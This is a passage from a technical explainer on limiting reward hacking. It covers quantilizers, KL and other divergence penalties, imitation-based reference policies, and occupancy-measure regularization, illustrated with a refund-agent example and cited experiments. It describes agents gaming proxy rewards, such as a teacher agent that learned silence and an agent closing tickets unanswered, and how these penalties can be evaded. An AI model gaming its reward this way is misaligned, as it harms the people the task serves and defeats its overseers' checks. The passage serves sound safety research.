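If a set of records includes rewards, a developer can use them to train a generative model, which learns to produce new examples similar to its training data. The developer can then ask the model for behavior whose reward was in the top 5%. Asking for examples with a particular property is called conditioning. Sampling from a perfect model conditioned in this way is the same as using a 0.05-quantilizer, and Carey built quantilizers in much the same way.

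Most human text has no reward attached, so the model has to be conditioned through the prompt. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a prompt that introduces a good and extremely capable person who is about to describe how they would do the task. With a single sample, the result should be about as capable and safe as such a person. Best-of-N sampling can improve on this, but it favors unlikely authors. The model might imitate a biologist more capable than any alive today, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

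The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation for a small amount of selection. A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't use a generative model, and that harmful behavior in the training data is a more serious problem than the computation needed for selection.

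A KL penalty also produces a reweighted version of the reference. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under such a penalty is:

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has the form of a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. The agent's odds of choosing C over B are therefore the reference policy's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the rewards and λ. If an imitator makes the reference odds a hundred times too high, the trained agent's odds will be too high by the same factor.

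### Close to the imitator but far from the person

Errors of this size are easy to produce. For problems with a limited number of states and actions, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) derives an imitator that gives an action this probability:

(times people took the action in this state + 1) / (times people were in this state + number of actions)

Suppose the company has logs of 100,000 ordinary tickets, 90 of which show Strategy C. The imitator gives C a probability of 91/100,004, which is very close to the true 0.0009. For a type of ticket that has never appeared in the logs, it gives each of the four strategies a probability of 1/4.

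If the staff would treat the new tickets like the old ones, their odds of choosing C over B are about 1 to 110, while the imitator's are 1 to 1. An agent that always closed the new tickets unanswered would have a divergence of 1.4 from the imitator and 7.0 from the staff. A 0.1-quantilizer based on the imitator would use D on every new ticket, or C on every one if someone corrected the simulator's error about D. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds, but only relative to an imitator that would close a quarter of these tickets unanswered.

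*Demonstration-Regularized RL* also proves that the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But safety depends on the divergence from the agent to the demonstrator, and KL divergence isn't symmetric. The proven result is an average over what the demonstrator does, so we can infer little from it about the probability that the imitator assigns to things the demonstrator never does.

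In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) begin their case against relying on imitators by proving that an agent can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to a person, without the agent being close to the person. The proof needs only two coins. The person's coin never lands heads, while the coin used by both the imitator and the agent lands heads 5% of the time.

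| Divergence | Value |
|---|---|
| From the agent to the imitator | 0 |
| From the person to the imitator | ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05 |
| From the agent to the person | Infinite |

The last value is infinite because the agent sometimes does something the person never does. Lowering the imitator's chance of heads can bring the middle value as close to zero as we like, but the last value stays infinite as long as heads remains possible.

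### Simple behavior in unprecedented situations

The coin example shows that an imitator could leave room for harmful behavior. Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator must leave this room, and that an optimizer can use it to earn nearly the highest possible reward.

Their ideal is a Bayesian imitator, which combines many hypotheses about how the person behaves. It weights each hypothesis by how simple it is and how well it fits the data, then averages the hypotheses' predictions using these weights. In the version they study, called Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight.

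Consider the hypothesis "the staff will follow their usual habits until 2027 and then close every ticket unanswered". Logs that end in 2026 can't count against it, because until then it makes the same predictions as "the staff will follow their usual habits". The proof generalizes this example:

1. Choose an event that has never happened before and that a short program can describe.
2. For every program that predicts the person's behavior, write a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions until the event happens, and from then on it predicts behavior that earns nearly the maximum reward.
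3. The copy needs extra instructions that describe the event, the reward and the score to reach, plus some fixed code for the search. If these take Δ bits, the copy's initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
4. Until the event happens, the original and the copy predict the same things, so the data can't change the ratio between their weights.
5. Every program has such a copy. When the event happens, the copies together hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the total weight.
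6. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. An agent that follows this policy for the rest of its life has a total divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits.

Divergences calculated with natural logarithms are in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The theorem as printed gives a limit about twice as large as the one used here, but the inequality in the proof supports the smaller limit. If Δ were 20, the copies would hold about a one-in-a-million share, and the agent would incur about 14 nats of divergence. It incurs this only once, however long the episode lasts. It can also wait for a suitable event, because copying the imitator in the meantime adds no divergence.

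The theorem doesn't depend on the person's character, so it applies even if the person would never behave this way. This behavior becomes a safety problem if getting nearly maximal reward is harmful, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for a very capable agent that could take control of its own reward.

More training data hardly helps. It can only make the simplest unprecedented event more complex, and the paper proves that this complexity grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. Some simple events will always be unprecedented, such as the first ticket of a new year. The paper compares this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Changing the measure of closeness doesn't easily solve the problem either. Total variation distance, for example, does worse even with a perfect imitator.

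How much the theorem matters in practice depends on Δ. The paper describes the fixed code as small, but it has to include a search over possible plans and a way to update beliefs. A departure budget (a limit on total divergence over an episode) of 20 nats allows only 29 bits, less than four characters of text. The theorem is unlikely to apply to a budget that tight. It is more relevant to long-running agents whose limit is set per step. At 0.01 nats per token (a word or piece of a word), an agent that writes a million tokens has a total budget of 10,000 nats, enough for a program of about 1,800 bytes.

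### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with small budgets. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. The reference policy was also Mixtral, in the base version trained only to predict text.

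They first tried the usual penalty per token, but couldn't find a weight that worked. Either the agent found a strategy that earned so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then built the agent so that it could not depart from the reference behavior by more than a set budget, and trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

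With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Staying silent used up the budget mainly at the beginning, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral predicts more of them. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but the agent still used almost all of it to move toward silence.

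GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose each side.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 20 against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| Budget 10 against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| Budget 20 against budget 10 | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The researchers then doubled the episodes to 512 tokens without raising the budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Even so, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per token would miss this.

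An agent can behave in a certain way every time and stay within 10 nats of the reference only if the reference gives that behavior a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This is reasonable, but nobody measured the agent's distance from real teachers. Web text probably includes some broken transcripts with empty turns, so the agent may have partly exploited faults in the data instead of Mixtral's uncertainty.

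Cohen and colleagues describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that Mixtral and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. In the theorem, the harmful behavior is simple because a short program can search for whatever earns the most reward. The experiment doesn't test that step, because silence is simple without any such search. The theorem's imitator is an idealization that no computer can run exactly. Cohen and colleagues argue that this imitator still matters because it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and imitators may come closer to it as they improve.

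In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader questions whether new situations are a special problem for imitators, since if an agent can predict what earns reward in a new situation, an imitator can probably predict what normal behavior would be. Another reader replies that reward generalizes further than imitation, because we can easily say that curing malaria deserves a high reward even if some of the steps are unlike anything a person would do. This is a good reason to want agents that act in unfamiliar ways, but it also means that an agent may keep finding high-scoring strategies in situations where the imitator's predictions are only guesses.

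### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), two of the same researchers, also argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitators are safe. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, whereas training pushes an advanced imitator toward being indistinguishable from people.

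Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that imitation learning is unsafe. One, from David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), starts from the premise that a model has to learn how people plan in order to imitate them well. Optimal planning may be simpler to describe than human planning, with all its habits and limits, so a model biased toward simple explanations might learn a superhuman planner with goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model has to fit all of its data, which show people planning as humans do. A model that predicted human behavior in most contexts and perfect optimization in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome".

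Another argument is that a language model might treat its own text as a story about a superintelligent AI that takes over the world, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model would be imitating a human author, who can describe a takeover in a story but can't devise a plan that would work in reality. This limit also makes it less worrying that a prompt might produce a deceptive AI character, at least when the developer draws only one sample.

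They are more cautious about the possibility that a network develops an internal process with its own goals, which imitates people during training and behaves differently afterward. Such a process would add nothing to the predictions except its approval of the imitation, so they expect training to gradually remove it. They add that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

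Critics object that no person has ever been in a position to take total control, so there are no data on what people would do in that position, which is an example of the coverage problem. But an imitator only about as capable as the people it copies is unlikely to get that opportunity.

The two papers are compatible. The cumbersome hypothesis that Cohen and Hutter dismiss, human behavior in most contexts and optimization in a special one, is the same kind of hypothesis that the theorem relies on. Both papers imply that a good imitator gives it a very small weight, and neither implies that the weight is zero. What happens next depends on how the developer uses the imitator. If it gives a harmful way of acting over a whole episode a probability of one in a million, the possibilities are:

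| Use of the imitator | Chance of the harmful behavior |
|---|---|
| Draw one episode | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Use a 0.1-quantilizer over whole episodes | At most 1 in 100,000 |
| Train an agent with a departure budget of 10 nats | Up to about 76% |
| Train an agent with a departure budget of 14 nats | Up to 100% |

The imitator's small weight on a behavior strongly protects someone who only samples from it, but an agent in training will still adopt the behavior if it earns enough reward and stays within the limit on divergence from the imitator. Cohen and Hutter make the same distinction when they limit their claim to imitators and contrast them with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they do consider an extinction risk.

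A developer who needs such an agent can keep the budget small or look for an imitator that gives harmful behavior less weight. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2022) proposes one that asks the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain.

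## Choosing how closeness is measured

Even with a good reference policy, the protection depends on how the developer measures the agent's distance from it. Some measures impose a large penalty for adopting a strategy that the staff almost never use, and others impose almost none.

### Four measures of distance

The four measures in the table compare the agent's probability for an action, π(a), with the reference policy's, π₀(a). The last column gives their values for an agent that uses a one-in-a-million strategy on 1% of tickets and otherwise behaves like the staff.

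| Measure | Definition | Value for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio | The largest value of π(a)/π₀(a) | 10,000 |
| Chi-squared (χ²) | The average of π(a)/π₀(a) over what the agent does, minus 1 | 100 |
| KL divergence | The average of ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] over what the agent does | 0.08 |
| Total variation | The total probability that moves from some actions to others | 0.01 |

If the strategy were a thousand times rarer among the staff, the probability ratio and chi-squared would both be a thousand times larger. The KL divergence would rise only to 0.15, and total variation would still be 0.01.

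### How common a rare event can become

A limit on KL divergence does restrict rare events, but only weakly. Let E be any event, such as the agent closing a ticket unanswered, with probability p under the reference policy and P under the agent. If we record only whether E happened, the two policies become harder to tell apart, so the divergence can only shrink:

KL ≥ P · ln(P/p) + (1 − P) · ln[(1 − P)/(1 − p)]

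Separating the logarithms on the right gives P · ln(1/p), a term that is never negative, and P · ln P + (1 − P) · ln(1 − P), which is never below −ln 2. Therefore:

P ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

This limit depends on the event's rarity only through its logarithm. With a cap on chi-squared divergence, P is at most p + √(χ² · p(1 − p)), which shrinks with the square root of p. With a cap on the probability ratio, the limit on P shrinks in proportion to p.

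The 0.1-quantilizer makes every action it keeps ten times as likely, which gives it a chi-squared of 9, a KL divergence of ln 10 (about 2.30 nats) and a total variation of 0.9. The next table shows how likely a rare event can become under limits set at these values.

| Limit | Event with a chance of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio of 10 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
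| Chi-squared of 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 0.0095% |
| KL divergence of 2.30 | 43% | 22% | 14% |
| Total variation of 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

These are upper limits, which an agent approaches only if the event brings it enough reward. They matter most for rare events that do enormous damage. The one-in-a-million database leak described earlier adds 1 to the staff's average hidden cost. That contribution could rise to 10 under the ratio cap, about 3,000 under the chi-squared limit, and more than 200,000 under the KL limit.

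### The refund agent under each measure

The best policy under a KL penalty reweights the reference probabilities by exp(r/λ). At λ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of Strategy C relative to the usual procedure by e⁴, or about 55, and the odds of Strategy D by e⁶, or about 403.

| Strategy | Staff | Agent with KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | Increase or decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: usual | 90% | 52.3% | × 0.58 |
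| B: thorough | 9.9% | 42.5% | × 4.3 |
| C: unanswered | 0.09% | 2.9% | × 32 |
| D: faulty form | 0.01% | 2.3% | × 234 |

This agent stays within about 0.56 nats of the staff, but its true value is 0.40, compared with 0.61 for the staff. The 0.1-quantilizer has about four times the divergence but a true value of 0.71. It does better because its divergence comes from using the thorough procedure more often, which many staff already use, and because it can't make Strategy C more than ten times as common as it is among the staff.

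A smaller or equal KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a safer agent. For each measure, the table below shows the policy with the highest simulated reward when the limit is set to the quantilizer's own value. Under the KL limit, this policy has the same exponential form as before, because such policies achieve the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*).

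| Limit | A | B | C | D | Simulated reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio of 10 | 0 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| Chi-squared of 9 | 0.6% | 97.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.803 | 0.623 |
| KL divergence of 2.30 | 23.1% | 49.3% | 8.7% | 18.9% | 0.847 | −0.25 |
| Total variation of 0.9 | 0 | 9.9% | 0.09% | 90% | 1.160 | 0.071 |

The chi-squared agent behaves almost like the quantilizer, though it uses C twice as often. The KL agent still handles almost a quarter of tickets in the usual way, which keeps its average log-ratio low even though it uses C and D far more than the staff do.

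The total variation agent moves as much probability as it can to the top-scoring strategy and leaves the rest unchanged. Its true value stays above zero only because D is fairly harmless. If someone corrected the simulator's error about D, the agent would close 90% of tickets unanswered, and its true value would fall to about −8.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent with a total variation limit takes any action more often than the reference policy does, that action is optimal for the reward. If the agent had raised the probability of a suboptimal action instead, moving a little of that probability to an optimal action would increase the reward without increasing the distance, so its policy could not have been the best one. All of the extra probability therefore goes to reward-maximizing actions, which a safety limit is supposed to restrain, even if the reference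 policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that the agent never does anything that is impossible under the reference policy.

The direction of the KL divergence matters too. HR-PPO, the driving method described earlier, averages the log-ratio over the reference policy's actions instead of the agent's. This discourages the agent from dropping familiar actions, but the penalty hardly depends on how rare a new action is. If an agent uses one rare strategy 90% of the time and otherwise acts like the staff, its divergence in this direction is about 2.3 nats, whether the staff use that strategy one time in a thousand or one time in a billion.

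*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) likewise finds this direction vulnerable to excessive rewards, and finds the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative, extremely vulnerable. That divergence can't exceed ln 2, so a large enough reward always outweighs a penalty based on it.

### When rewards or harms can be extreme

A KL limit can fail completely if the reward has no maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of true value and an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of that size. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true value is not heavy-tailed, the true value of such policies approaches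 the reference policy's as the KL divergence approaches zero, no matter how high their proxy reward is.

The proof constructs a policy that copies the reference policy except that it slightly raises the chance of an extreme reward. Suppose the reference policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so its chance of a reward above one million is one in 10¹⁸. An agent that raises this chance to one in 10,000 gains at least 100 in average reward, with a divergence of only 0.003 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post about the same result, warns that such an agent would be hard to detect because it almost always acts like the reference policy.

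The post suggests two remedies: capping the probability ratio, as quantilizers do, or giving the reward a maximum. Kwa and colleagues caution that a maximum can distort the goal. For example, if a trading agent's rewards are clipped at some level, it gets no extra penalty for losses beyond that level.

The refund agent's reward never exceeds 1.20, so it can't be exploited in this way. But the same construction works for any heavy-tailed quantity, including hidden cost, so a reward with a maximum doesn't by itself limit the harm. How much the developer needs to assume about that harm depends on the measure:

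- With a cap on the probability ratio, the reference policy's average hidden cost must be finite.
- With chi-squared, the variance of its hidden cost must be finite too. The average then rises by at most √χ² times the standard deviation.
- With KL divergence, very large costs must become exponentially rare.
- With total variation, there must be a maximum possible cost.

Reward models for language models don't seem to have heavy tails so far. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts. The reward distributions mostly looked close to normal, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts that the larger model would score too highly. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence from reference behavior and raise the average reward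 by only about 0.02. They could not search all possible texts, and they expect heavy tails to be more likely where rewards come from the real world, as financial returns do.

However, light tails alone don't make a KL penalty sufficient. The paper's result that true value rises as the penalty weakens also requires the error to be independent of true value. Other researchers have seen true value fall under heavy optimization even when reward models have light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors and true value are related. The refund agent shows how this can happen. Strategy C scores well because it skips the work that customers need.

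Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to this result by using Rényi divergences, a family in which a higher order gives more weight to large probability ratios. KL divergence is the limit at order 1. At order 2, the divergence equals ln(1 + χ²), and as the order goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. They prove that using any order above 1 keeps the average reward bounded for a broad class of heavy tails, but the class excludes tails as heavy as the 1/t³ in the example above.

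In the experiments, higher orders kept the proxy and true rewards better aligned than KL did. Because common reward models appeared light-tailed, the researchers had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially or search for texts that exploited the reward model. The results are therefore evidence about what would happen with heavy-tailed rewards, but not about how often developers will encounter them.

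### Distance without direction

No measure of distance distinguishes a harmful departure from a useful one. If Strategy C and a much better refund procedure were equally rare among the staff and earned the same simulated reward, all four measures would give the same result for both.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related limit for language models trained with a verifier, an automated check that accepts or rejects each answer. A verifier can accept wrong answers, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. The paper considers a method that has access to everything the training produces, including all prompts, answers, verdicts and changes to the model, but has no other information about which answers are right.

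Suppose the verifier accepts two answers, one right and one wrong. If their correctness were swapped, the training record would be the same, so the record does not show which answer is wrong. No method that relies only on this record can therefore guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing right ones. This includes regularization, which uses only the policy and the verifier. A KL penalty limits how much the policy changes, but the reward determines the direction of the change.

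This doesn't contradict the quantilizer's guarantee, which relies on outside information that the reference policy's hidden cost is low. The guarantee is also weaker, because it limits how much harm can grow but doesn't imply that harm will fall. To reduce wrong answers selectively, Moya and colleagues have auditors check some accepted answers and use the results to correct the training. This works if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the verifier.

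### Close actions, distant situations

In tasks with many steps, small changes in action can lead to very different situations. Suppose each decision lengthens or shortens a long queue by one customer, and the staff do each half the time. An agent that lengthens the queue 55% of the time has a KL divergence from the staff's behavior of only 0.005 nats per decision. After 1,000 decisions, the agent's queue has grown by 100 customers on average, whereas the staff's would typically have grown or shrunk by about 30.

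The divergences over a whole episode add up to 5 nats, so a departure budget for the episode would detect the change, while a penalty on the average per decision would hardly detect it. A more direct method is to compare occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that the two policies visit over time. The agent's long queues would then count as a departure because queues almost never get that long under the staff.

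Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show this with a simulator of a diabetic patient. An agent rewarded for lowering costs gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty based only on differences in actions can guarantee a minimum for the agent's true reward.

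### A guarantee for correlated rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues give a guarantee for occupancy measures. It starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy reward because it matches what they want in ordinary behavior. In traffic, for example, higher average speeds usually mean shorter journeys. A proxy is correlated if it has a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

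Let ΔR be the agent's improvement over the reference policy in average true reward and ΔR̃ its improvement in average proxy reward. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. If the agent never visits a state and action that the reference policy never visits, then:

ΔR/σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [ΔR̃/σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

Here χ² compares the two occupancy measures. If the right-hand side is above zero, the agent earns more true reward than the reference policy, even though nobody has measured the agent's true reward. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will achieve this. It also leads to the training objective of maximizing the proxy reward minus σ̃ · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². The penalty shrinks as the proxy more closely matches the true reward.

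The refund example shows a difficulty with this reasoning. Over the staff's behavior, the correlation between simulated reward and true value is only 0.014, because the rare but very harmful Strategy C accounts for most of the variation in true value. If C were worth −10 instead of −9, the correlation would be negative and the theorem would not apply. An auditor who checked 1,000 of the staff's tickets would have about a 37% chance of finding neither C nor D. In that case, simulated reward and true value would match on every ticket in the sample, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero.

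A guarantee based on correlation thus depends heavily on the rare events that are hardest to find in the records. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten it by calculating the worst true reward that would still have the given correlation:

ΔR/σ ≥ ρ · x − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − x²), where x = ΔR̃/σ̃

With the correct correlation, the first theorem guarantees that the 0.1-quantilizer's true value is no more than 0.45 below the staff's, and the tighter version reduces this to 0.09. Taylor's bound guarantees an improvement of 0.10, which is what the quantilizer achieves. This guarantee is stronger because it rests on the assumptions that hidden cost is never negative and that someone knows the staff's average.

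### Experiments with exact simulators

The occupancy measure of a large task is too complicated to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratios with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the agent's behavior from the reference policy's. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

1. Run the agent and record the states and actions it visits.
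2. Train the discriminator to distinguish these from states and actions that the reference policy visits. Its output, d, estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures.
3. Subtract a penalty proportional to e^d, the estimated ratio, from the reward at each step.
4. Update the agent with PPO.

They tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and tomato watering, the kinds of task in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tried to repair the reward. They also tested it on a chatbot trained on a small reward model's scores, and used a larger model's scores as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

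| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
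| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The agents were trained and tested in the same coded simulators, so the simulators were the true environment and made no prediction errors. The failures in the first row came from the reward, so an uncertainty penalty would not have prevented them. In the traffic simulator, blocking the highway on-ramp raised the average speed but left the cars on the ramp waiting indefinitely. Staying close to the reference policy prevented this failure because human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp for long. With the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, the agent did about twice as well as the reference policy.

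Comparing states as well as actions made the larger difference. On the pandemic and insulin tasks, penalties on actions alone brought no real improvement over the reference policy, while penalties that included states reduced the insulin agent's losses by about a third. The chatbot gives a single response to each prompt, so the two kinds of closeness are the same and there are no separate results for states.

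Chi-squared usually had only a small advantage over KL. In a test that compared only the states, KL did slightly better than chi-squared on the pandemic task (−10.24 versus −10.68). In traffic, the same KL penalty gave a good median, −1.34, but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one run must have failed badly.

Staying close to the reference policy also limited how much the agents could improve. On the pandemic task, even the best of the restrained agents closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues, too, needed the true reward to choose the penalty weights.

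Liu and colleagues later found that ORPO's discriminator had received too little training, so its estimates were poor and some agents still visited states and actions that the reference policy never visits. More discriminator training greatly reduced these visits and made the agents more robust. They then trained agents against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, which improved worst-case results further. On the chatbot task, they also tried an ensemble of reward models, but this improved only slightly on the reference policy.

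On the pandemic and insulin tasks, they saw no visits to states outside the reference behavior, but they acknowledge that the discriminator may have failed to recognize them. This is a practical drawback of occupancy measures, because a discriminator has to learn from examples, whereas a developer can read the probability of an action directly from an imitation model. With 100,000 recorded situations, a discriminator can't distinguish a missing situation that the staff would reach once in a million times from one they would reach once in a billion. Chi-squared would be a thousand times larger in the second case, so the measures that protect best against rare strategies also depend most on ratios that are hard to estimate.

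## Setting how far the agent may depart

After choosing a measure of distance, the developer still has to decide how much distance to allow. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that developers usually find this limit by trial and error, although they want to keep a risk below some level. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula for the penalty weight starts from the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, but a developer can also start from the harm.

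### From a tolerable rate to a limit

1. Name the harm by its result, not by the strategy that causes it. "The customer never hears back" covers Strategy C and every other way of ignoring a customer.
2. Estimate how often the harm happens under the reference policy, and use the upper end of the estimate.
3. Decide what rate would be tolerable.
4. Calculate the limit that keeps the agent below this rate.
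5. Run the trained agent and check both its distance from the reference and its rate of harm on sampled episodes.

Suppose an auditor follows up 10,000 of the staff's old tickets and finds nine customers who never heard back. The auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.16%. If the company can tolerate 1%, the agent may make this harm about six times as common, so the cap on the probability ratio is 6.

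For a KL budget, we can put the same two numbers into the earlier inequality for rare events, with a reference rate of p = 0.0016 and a tolerable rate of P = 0.01, which gives 0.010 nats per ticket. Both limits keep unanswered tickets below 1%, but the ratio cap leaves much more room for improvement. With the cap, the refund agent uses the thorough procedure on 59% of tickets and reaches a true value of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the staff. With the KL budget, it can use that procedure on at most about 14% of tickets, and its true value stays at about 0.61.

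The limits also differ for harms that nobody named. The ratio cap lets any other event become at most six times as common as it was among the staff, while the KL budget could let a one-in-a-million event become about 1,600 times as common.

Checking the ratio cap in step 5 only requires comparing two probabilities for each sampled action. For the KL budget, the developer records ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] for each action and adds these up over the episode. The average over many episodes is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, as *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) explains for single tokens. The common shortcut of squaring the log-ratio gives only an approximation. The average can still miss a rare strategy. If the agent uses a strategy in one of every 1,000 episodes, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of not containing it. Reading the episodes with the largest log-ratios is therefore worthwhile,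 whatever the average.

Prinster and colleagues' method estimates the risk and calculates the limit automatically, but the developer still chooses how much risk is tolerable. The method needs an optimized agent and records of a safe policy's actions that show which actions broke a constraint. It tries caps in increasing order. For each cap, it limits the agent's probability for every action to the cap times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It estimates the risk by weighting each recorded violation by how much more likely the action is under the capped probabilities than under the safe policy, and it stops before the estimate exceeds the tolerable risk. The deployed agent draws candidate actions and rejects some at random, so that the ones it keeps follow the capped probabilities.

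The estimate includes an allowance for the worst possible outcome of the next action. With 1,000 records, a largest ratio of 10 and a worst loss of 1, this allowance is 10/1,010, or about 1%, even if the records show no violations. A small number of records therefore can't justify a large departure.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average risk stays within the tolerable level, plus a term that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one record were different. The guarantee covers the average over all situations, not each situation, and it assumes that the mix of situations stays the same. It also covers only recorded violations, so if the company's records list an unanswered ticket as "closed", the method will treat it as harmless.

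### Why the limit has to cover the whole episode

KL divergence adds up over the steps of an episode:

D(episode) = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

Dₜ is the divergence at step t, averaged over the situations the agent reaches. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 tickets a day, and the staff abandon the entire queue on one day in 20,000. An agent that abandons the queue every day has a divergence of ln 20,000, or 9.9 nats, per day. This averages less than 0.010 nats per ticket, so it fits within the KL budget calculated above if the company checks only the average.

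Many training objectives use such an average. The objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open language model, divides both the reward term and the KL penalty by the number of tokens in the response. A departure of 14 nats then adds 0.014 to the average divergence of a 1,000-token response but only 0.00014 to that of a 100,000-token response, so the penalty is a hundred times smaller even though the harm may be the same. This matters most for agents because their episodes can be very long, and a few unusual actions may be enough to reach a situation where the reference policy itself would continue the harmful behavior, as with the silent teacher.

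A budget for the whole episode closes this gap, but it must be very small to keep a rare harm rare. If the company would tolerate an abandoned queue on one day in 1,000, the same inequality gives a budget of 0.002 nats for the whole day, so the agent could learn almost nothing. Budgets of 10 or 20 nats, like those in the Mixtral experiment, only stop the agent from consistently doing something that the reference policy does less than once in 22,000 or 500 million episodes, respectively. Capping the probability ratio of the whole day's behavior at 20 would be enough to keep the harm rare. But it would also prevent the agent from switching to the thorough procedure on every ticket, so the company may prefer to cap each ticket and separately block the few combinations it knows to be dangerous.

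### Why a fixed penalty can fail suddenly

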